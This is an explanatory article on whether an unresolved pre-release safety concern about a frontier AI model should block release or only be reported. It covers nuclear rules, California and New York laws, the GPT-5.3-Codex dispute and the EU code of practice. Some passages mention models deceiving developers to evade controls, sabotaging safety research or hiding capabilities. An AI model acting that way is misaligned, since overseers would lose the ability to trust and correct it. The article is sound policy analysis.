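# Blocking or reporting: what should happen when a safety concern about a frontier AI model is unresolved before release

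## The difference between blocking a release and reporting a concern

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Under several laws and bills, a model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting a release, but the two groups are not identical.

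Tests do not always give a clear answer by the planned release date. A stated safety concern about a model is unresolved if nobody has confirmed it or ruled it out by then. Under a fail-closed rule, the release stays blocked until someone with the formal power to decide allows it. Under report-based escalation, the developer must tell an authority about the concern but may release the model in the meantime. The same people can receive the same information under both rules, but if they do nothing, only report-based escalation lets the developer release the model.

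### Three days before launch

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, an outside evaluator sends in the results of her cyberattack tests. In ten attempts to break into a copy of a company network, the model succeeded twice and failed three times. The other five attempts ended when the test software hit its time limit, with the model already partway inside. She writes that she cannot rule out that the model would give an attacker serious help. A longer test would settle the matter, but it takes five days, so the results would come on Saturday, two days after the release.

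Suppose first that the company has a fail-closed rule and that its chief safety officer has the power to decide. On Monday at 10 a.m. a hold begins, the period in which the release is blocked while a decision is pending. The evaluator doesn't need to persuade anyone first. By Monday afternoon the safety officer and the launch team have read her report. On Tuesday the launch team replies that models already on the market can do as much and that five time-outs prove nothing. They may be right, but the hold stays until the safety officer signs a decision. On Wednesday he is undecided, ill or waiting for the lawyers. Thursday at 10 a.m. passes and the release is still blocked. From then on, the launch team has to press him for an authorized decision, which is a recorded decision to release, restrict or refuse, made by someone with the formal power to make it. He could have signed one on Wednesday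 that opened the model to a few vetted security firms, or he can wait until Saturday.

In the same week under report-based escalation, the evaluator's report arrives on Monday at 10 a.m., and the company has 24 hours to inform a government office. A company lawyer sends the notice that evening. On Tuesday an official reads it and writes back with two questions. Only the developer can stop the launch, so anyone who wants a different outcome has to persuade the company's managers before Thursday. On Wednesday the official's questions are still unanswered. On Thursday at 10 a.m. the developer releases the model, having fully complied with its duty. The longer test finishes on Saturday. If the model fails every time, customers have had two days of use that a hold would have denied them, but if it breaks in eight times out of ten, attackers have had those two days as well.

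The rules differ mainly in who must obtain a decision. Under the fail-closed rule it is the people who want to release the model, while under the report-based rule it is the people who want to stop the release, who usually have less time and less information about the model.

### Where "fail-closed" comes from

Engineers use the terms "fail-closed" and "fail-open" for equipment that loses power or control. A valve is fail-closed if a spring shuts it when the air pressure that operates it is lost, and fail-open if the spring opens it. The designer picks whichever position does less damage. A valve on the fuel line to a burner should close, since unburnt gas might otherwise collect, while a valve on a cooling line should usually open. Designers of electric door locks face the same choice, and when the power fails, a fire exit should unlock but a bank vault should stay locked.

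A release rule fails when nobody makes the decision, for example because the official is away, the committee is split, or the agency has too few staff to read what it receives. Under a fail-closed rule, the model then stays unreleased. Report-based escalation is a fail-open rule with a duty to notify, so the concern must be reported but the release can go ahead. Failing closed is not the safer choice in every engineered system, so anyone who proposes it for AI models has to argue that wrongly releasing a model does more harm than wrongly delaying one.

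### Nuclear plants use both rules

American nuclear power plants work under both kinds of rule. Each plant's operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes technical specifications, including limiting conditions for operation. The *Technical specifications* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.36, defines these conditions as the lowest performance levels of equipment that safe operation requires. When a reactor does not meet one, the operator must shut it down or "follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until it does.

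The regulation itself does not set the time limits. They are in each plant's specifications, which in their modern format have three columns: the condition, the required action and the completion time. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives eight days as an example of a completion time. It also describes a programme under which a plant can justify a longer time, up to 30 days, using its own risk calculations. Under the NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, the duty to act begins when someone discovers that the plant does not meet the condition, so nobody can postpone it by arguing about whether the fault matters. For cases that the listed actions did not cover, a 1980 NRC letter set a default that required no further decision: unless the operator corrected the problem first, the plant had to reach hot standby within 1 hour,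 hot shutdown within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30, a total of 37 hours.

A stricter rule covers safety limits, the bounds on variables such as pressure that protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, operation "must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission." This rule is fail-closed, since the reactor stays shut down without that authorization even if the operator is confident in the repair.

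A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72), governs reporting. An operator who starts a shutdown that the technical specifications require must notify the NRC within four hours. The limit is eight hours if the plant is in a seriously degraded condition, or in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety." That last category is the closest nuclear equivalent to the evaluator's doubt. During the event, the operator must also report the results of further assessments and anything about the plant's behaviour that it does not understand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* rule requires a written report on certain events within 60 days of discovery. The requirement to shut down the reactor comes from the technical specifications, not from these notices,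 and applies whether or not the NRC responds.

Reporting can also be a burden. In a petition dated August 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to drop the requirement to report non-emergency events immediately. The rules requiring reports within four or eight hours were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

Under the nuclear pattern, the developer in the invented case could release on Thursday on condition that it finish the longer test by, say, the following Monday, and would have to take the model offline if it had not. But a nuclear operator knows in advance which pump matters and how long the plant can do without it, because technical specifications derive from a safety analysis of the plant. Developers of frontier models have no such list. Stopping a reactor is also hazardous, because a shutdown can disturb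 the reactor's water supply when the backup systems are weak. The NRC therefore compared the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run when safety equipment is degraded. Holding back an unreleased model creates no such hazard, so a fail-closed default is easier to defend before a launch than during operation.

### What a rule has to settle

To turn "block until someone decides" into a rule that a company or an agency could apply, a drafter has to specify what triggers a block, who decides, what standard of proof applies, what happens if the decision-maker does not respond, and how a decision can be appealed.

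The trigger for blocking a release or reporting a concern could be an evaluator's written doubt, a test score above a threshold, or an actual event. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model. An evaluator's doubt before launch is not such an incident. The same law and the federal FRONTIER bill define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage, caused in one of several listed ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers will not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others respond by adding a particular set of safeguards. Under the second approach, an evaluator's finding might lead to tighter filters and a launch on schedule.

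It matters who decides whether to block a release, because the possible decision-makers have different incentives. The head of the launch team answers for the delay. A safety officer may answer for the harm but works for the same chief executive. A regulator doesn't answer for the delay or work for the chief executive, but it knows the model less well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a gradual shift from companies making this decision to a regulator making it. Companies would first share their safety test results with government. In time, a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a potentially high-risk model can be released, which Belfield calls "release gate regulation." The regulator could also send the developer back for more tests, safeguards or training.

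The same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes under different standards of proof. Among the policies METR compared, the one from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, requires in-depth tests whenever preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a hazardous ability. Amazon's policy commits the company to safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, G42's policy would require the longer test after the evaluator's five time-outs, while Amazon's would not require anything yet.

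Requiring certainty does not work either. OpenAI's policy treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques keep revealing more abilities. If that is right, no test can rule out an ability, and a fail-closed rule that required such proof would block every release. The rule needs to state which test result is enough to settle the doubt, for instance no more than two break-ins in ten attempts of 48 hours each. It also needs a safety margin below the danger level to allow for error in the tests, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit this margin.

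In both versions of the hypothetical week, the outcome depended on what happens when no one responds. Appeals are easier to overlook. The evaluator may want to appeal to someone above the safety officer if he releases the model, and the developer may want to contest a refusal. It matters whether the model stays on hold during an appeal. If the developer's appeal lifts the hold, a fail-closed rule becomes fail-open for anyone willing to file one. The appeal body also needs written reasons for the release decision, so that it doesn't have to guess at them. Nuclear reactor operators already have to keep a similar record. After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must record the cause and the basis for its corrective action.

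### Rules between the two

Many real rules mix the two defaults. Under deemed approval, if the authority hasn't answered by a deadline, the developer has permission to release. Under a fixed waiting period, the developer must give notice and wait a set number of days, after which it may release without permission. Under an emergency order, the government suspends or restricts a model because it has found an imminent risk. Several bills before the US Congress would create this power. The table applies each rule to the invented case, assuming the developer gave notice on Monday at 10 a.m. and nobody has answered.

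| Rule | Thursday, 10 a.m. | Who must act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | No release | The developer must obtain a decision |
| Waiting period of 7 days | No release until next Monday | An official must find legal grounds to stop it by then |
| Deemed approval after 48 hours | Release, with permission | An official had to object by Wednesday, 10 a.m. |
| Report, with emergency orders available | Release | An official must show imminent risk |
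| Report only | Release | The evaluator or official must persuade the developer |

Deemed approval is formally a licensing system, but with an understaffed agency it works much like a duty to report. It may be worse for the authority afterwards, because the developer can point to a permission that nobody consciously gave. The waiting period works better in this case, but only because seven days is longer than the five-day test. With a three-day period, the model would be released on Thursday with the question still open. Emergency orders are poorly suited to unresolved concerns because "I cannot rule it out" falls well short of a finding of imminent risk, so the power is most useful once the Saturday results are in.

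### Why release is the decision point

The default matters more when the developer cannot undo the release. With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. The developer can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. If Saturday's results are bad, it can cut off the attackers that day, though it cannot undo what they did on Thursday and Friday. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and strip out the safeguards. METR noted in an earlier version of its comparison that safeguards on deployment work only while the weights are securely in the developer's possession. Report-based escalation is at least arguable for a hosted model if the developer can withdraw access quickly. For published weights, the report may come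 too late to affect the most important decision, which is whether to publish them.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few vetted customers and then more widely, which replaces one irreversible decision with several smaller ones it can reverse.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, comes before any of this. In the invented case, the company's engineers might have been using the model for six weeks by Monday, perhaps with access to the company's code and servers. A hold on public release would not stop that use, and a model that can break into networks would already be inside the company's network. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use the most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases. Some of the researchers they cite suspect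 that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions.

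## California and New York: from a ban on unsafe release to a duty to report

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it without the ban. California's replacement, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and the rewritten RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, but neither lets officials block a release because a safety concern is unresolved.

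### What the two bans would have done

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some costly adaptations of them. Under the bill's text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not make such a model available to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The ban also applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

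However, the bill did not require any official to approve a release. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. A senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after the release. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance, not individual models. If the attorney general believed that a release broke the law, he could sue and ask a court for an injunction.

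Under SB 1047, the company in the invented case would have had to decide for itself whether the five time-outs in the evaluator's report left an unreasonable risk. If it wrongly released the model and the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that cost 500 million dollars to train, those maximums would be 50 million and 150 million dollars. But if the company judged the risk reasonable, it could launch on Thursday unless the attorney general heard about the report and won a court order in time. SB 1047 therefore banned dangerous releases but did not automatically delay a release whose safety was in doubt. The duty to assess came closest to a fail-closed rule, because a developer that had not done the assessment could not lawfully release.

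AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version of the bill that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025. A single sentence barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of the same four kinds or through a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. As in California, "deploy" included the developer's own use. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

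An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill also required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed both provisions before the vote but kept the ban on unsafe releases. The state could still go to court over an unsafe release, but it had fewer ways to learn of one beforehand.

### Why the governors objected

In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main criticism, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported, was that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security." The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* quotes him as objecting that the bill ignored whether a system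 was deployed in high-risk settings and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large one. These objections concern which models the bill covered more than whether a dangerous model should stay off the market.

The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that most of the required safeguards came down to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." California later enacted roughly that part of the bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, to rewrite his new bill, SB 53, along the same lines. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as much narrower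 than SB 1047 and "very light-touch." Another legislative analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

Industry groups criticized New York's bill as soon as it passed. The AI Alliance Association, quoted in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. It expected companies to withhold advanced models from New York rather than make safer ones, and said the required safety protocol would create "busy work" that would distract from existing efforts to find risks. A supporter told IAPP that the legislature was acting before harms occurred.

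In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Unlike Newsom, she could sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature would pass a second bill changing it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) notes that no law obliges the legislature to keep such a promise, though none has broken one, and that Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies, against the wishes of the sponsors, who wanted stronger limits. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026. It repealed the article that contained the ban and replaced it with text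 that, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), "closely tracks" California's.

The complaint that "unreasonable risk" is vague has some merit. The term sets no numerical threshold, and a developer with five timed-out tests could not have looked up whether the standard barred release. But New York could have fixed this by defining the standard or by naming someone to apply it to each case, and it removed the standard instead.

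### SB 53 step by step

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

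A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten things, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

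Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day of release, with basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. There is no minimum notice period, so a company can post the report at the moment of release. In the invented case, the public might learn of the evaluator's doubt at 10 a.m. on Thursday, when the model is already available.

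**Internal use.** A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are the only routine way the state might learn of an unresolved concern before a release. They may come too late, because a model can go from first internal use to public launch between two summaries.

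**Incidents.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts once it has caused harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is the only kind of incident that counts without an injury, and the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

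**Whistleblowers.** Under SB 53, a developer may not punish or silence an employee who works on the risk of such incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The rule covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief officers and directors each quarter. These intervals suit an investigation better than a concern raised three days before launch. SB 53 protects only employees with safety responsibilities, so the outside evaluator could not rely on it. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

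Each violation carries a penalty of up to 1 million dollars, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to comply with one's own framework. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds 500 million dollars, so the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

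New York's amended act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of this. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, counted from when they reasonably believe one has happened. Later violations can cost up to 3 million dollars. The schedule for internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the act contains no whistleblower protection of its own. "Deploy" now means making a model available to others, so a company's own use no longer counts. The amended act reduces what a developer has to do about a relevant risk, but it counts more risks as relevant. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the earlier text counted harm done by a third party only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and that the amended act dropped this limit.

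| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Act provides for a court order against a release | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
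| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |

### What an official can do with a report

Suppose the evaluator's finding does reach California's Office of Emergency Services, perhaps in a quarterly summary. SB 53 allows the office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. The act does not let the office order another test, set conditions on a release or postpone one. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but the act mentions injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation. Other state laws still apply, and the attorney general might seek a court order under one of them.

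New York's legislators stated a less ambitious purpose for incident reporting than California's did. In their findings, California's legislators describe incident reports as enabling the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively." New York's legislators copied the sentence but shortened the phrase to "monitor effectively."

New York has one rule that blocks a release by default. Under the amended act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and contains nothing about whether a particular model is safe. It is due every two years, or sooner if the details change, and the penalty for not having one is 1,000 dollars a day. The new office can also write rules,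 a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) lists among the law's main features. The act gives additional reporting and publication requirements as examples of what those rules might include. Because the power is for implementing a transparency law, it would be hard to use it to make developers wait for permission.

A company's duty to follow its own framework is the most likely source of delay. If the framework forbids release until the company's safety officer has signed a decision, releasing without that signature breaks state law. The hypothetical company's fail-closed rule would then have legal force. Most of the company policies that METR compared contain conditions for halting a release, which the duty could make enforceable.

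It has limits too. A framework that promises only to "consider" further safeguards creates almost no duty, and a company that writes precise promises risks more penalties than one that writes vague ones. SB 53 also gives companies 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks. Read literally, this would let a company amend its framework, release the model the next day and explain the amendment four weeks later.

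### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A release by OpenAI tested this indirect block within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 the company launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous abilities by level. OpenAI explained in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was acting as a precaution. The concern was therefore unresolved in the sense used here. OpenAI assumed that the model did reach the threshold and released it with matching safeguards, which Fortune (2026) listed as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the advanced abilities, and enforcement backed by threat intelligence.

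The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this was not enough. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that, for models with High cyber risk, the framework also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch, and so had broken both its framework and SB 53.

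OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework and that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. Under that clarification, the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

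OpenAI weakens this reply by also acknowledging that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

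OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards even though it could not show that the model had High cyber ability, but it left out the safeguards for long-range autonomy even though it could not conclusively show that the model lacked that ability. Both choices may be defensible on the evidence OpenAI had, but the company made them alone and settled the meaning of its own rule in a document it published on launch day. Under a fail-closed rule with an outside decision-maker, someone else would have had to accept the narrower reading of that rule before the release. Under SB 53, the attorney general was the first outsider with any power over the question, and only after the release.

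In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither the Midas Project nor Encode can sue for the penalty, because under SB 53 only the attorney general can. If the attorney general sued, a court would have to interpret an ambiguous promise that a company wrote for itself. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

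The two groups returned to the argument in July 2026 over OpenAI models in internal use. Calvin told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that one of the models appeared to meet the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. At the Critical level, the framework prescribes safeguards "that need to be implemented before development can continue." If he is right, the framework could block work inside the company as well as a public launch. SB 53 would support such a block, since it requires companies to follow their frameworks, which must cover internal use. But the company would still decide whether its model had reached the Critical level.

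### Audits and certificates

An independent auditor could take part of that judgment away from the developer. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, while Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. In California, AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state. An early version of the state's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

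An auditor with access to test records might find the five time-outs that a state office would never receive, and might notice that a company had interpreted its framework in the most convenient way. An audit's effect on a release depends on timing. A yearly audit, like the one SB 1047 would have required, mostly examines models that have already been released. A certificate that a developer seeks before launch comes closer to a hold, but if certification is voluntary, a developer that launches without it loses only the legal protection it offers.

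### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows how to write a good release standard. A ban on "unreasonable risk" leaves each company to guess what counts as unreasonable, and a detailed technical test fixed in law could soon be out of date. Published frameworks and test summaries let legislators see what developers do before deciding what to require. California's lawmakers made this case in SB 53's findings, noting that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that reporting across the industry was not consistent or sufficient. Reporting is also much less of a burden on companies than a delayed launch, which matters to a state that wants to keep its AI companies.

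The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the argument up to a point. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report. OpenAI had published such documents before any law required it to, so their existence can't be credited to SB 53. The law added a possible penalty for breaking the framework and a reason for the company to answer in public. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little: a company can choose and change its own plan, but must not violate it or lie about it.

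Critics can answer that the information arrives too late to affect the release decision. An analysis for the California State Assembly warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if AI abilities jump suddenly. If a developer publishes a model's weights and a transparency report together, the public would learn about a danger that nobody could then remove. The light burden of reporting is also a weak argument for it if the only sanction is a penalty that a large developer can pay from a few hours' revenue.

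The bans would have answered only part of this criticism. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the differences between the two states' bills, and New York lost a legal standard, a possible injunction and much larger penalties when it was removed. But neither state's bill would have automatically put a release on hold while a safety concern was unresolved. Under both, the state would have had to discover the problem, go to court and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, and the developer could have released the model in the meantime. The state would have found it difficult to win such a case before the release date if an evaluator could say only that she could not rule out serious harm.

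## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union has something close to the bans on unsafe release that California and New York dropped, but each company applies it to itself. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, a developer promises not to release a model unless it has found the risks acceptable. The developer also sends the regulator a detailed report, normally by the day of release, but doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

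The code supplements the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's strictest duties for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," its closest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced abilities, and must report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

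The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted over nine months, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show equivalent compliance by other means, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI has signed. The European Commission (2025) lists the signatories on its web page about the code.

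A signatory that breaches the code does not automatically break the law, but the Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. California's SB 53 is stricter on this point because a large developer violates the law if it breaches its own framework.

### How a company decides whether a risk is acceptable

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If it cannot find them acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

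The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in a safety framework. It must define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, at least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and explain why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable.

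The company then has to apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for three sources of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do, and users may get around the safeguards.

In the invented case that opens this reference, two of the ten break-in attempts succeeded and five timed out. Suppose the company's framework treats five break-ins out of ten as unacceptable. The model passes if the company counts only the completed break-ins, but the true score is seven if all five unfinished attempts would have succeeded. A company that counts all five time-outs as successes would have to find the risk unacceptable or run the longer test. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate," so a company could also count just one or two of them and release on schedule.

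Under the code, signatories may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that is still undecided when release is due must therefore wait. The rule also covers use within the company, so it applies to engineers working with the model before release. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary," so it could still launch the model to a limited group, such as vetted security firms.

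This hold is weak because the company can decide to end it. The code treats responsibility as adequately divided if one executive manages the risks, a second monitors how the company handles them, and a board committee oversees both executives. The first executive may also run research or products, but the second must not. The code doesn't give the second executive a veto, so the head of product could still persuade the company to lift the hold.

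### What the AI Office receives, and when

Signatories give two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first is the framework, which a signatory must confirm at least two weeks before releasing the model and send to the office unredacted within five business days of confirming it. The office should therefore have the company's criteria about a week before launch, but not the test results.

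A company that wrote its first criteria on launch day would break the two-week rule. The code sets no such lead time for updates to an existing framework, but the company must explain each update and send it to the AI Office within five business days. The rule therefore probably would not have stopped OpenAI from clarifying its framework on the day it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

The second document is the model report, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, sets out in full. It must contain:

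- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
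- any available reports by the outside evaluators.

The model report must contain far more than the summary that SB 53 requires. The company must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" it places the model on the market. The company may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification, the account of the decision and any developments that materially change the overall risk landscape. The detailed test results and the evaluator's own report can come later.

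If the developer in the invented case used this extension, it could launch on Thursday and send the full report three weeks later, 19 days after the longer test finished. The interim report should at least mention how the evaluator's doubt affected the decision, so an attentive official could ask for the evaluator's own report sooner.

The evaluator can also inform the AI Office directly. The code lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a company does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks if they obtained that information through work for the company. This wording could cover an outside evaluator, whom SB 53 does not protect. But it is only an example of good practice, and the experts who chaired the drafting considered the existing legal protection inadequate. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

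If the longer test shows eight break-ins out of ten after launch, the company must update its report within a reasonable time and reconsider whether the model can stay on the market. If a deliberate change to the model, such as further training, requires a new report, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

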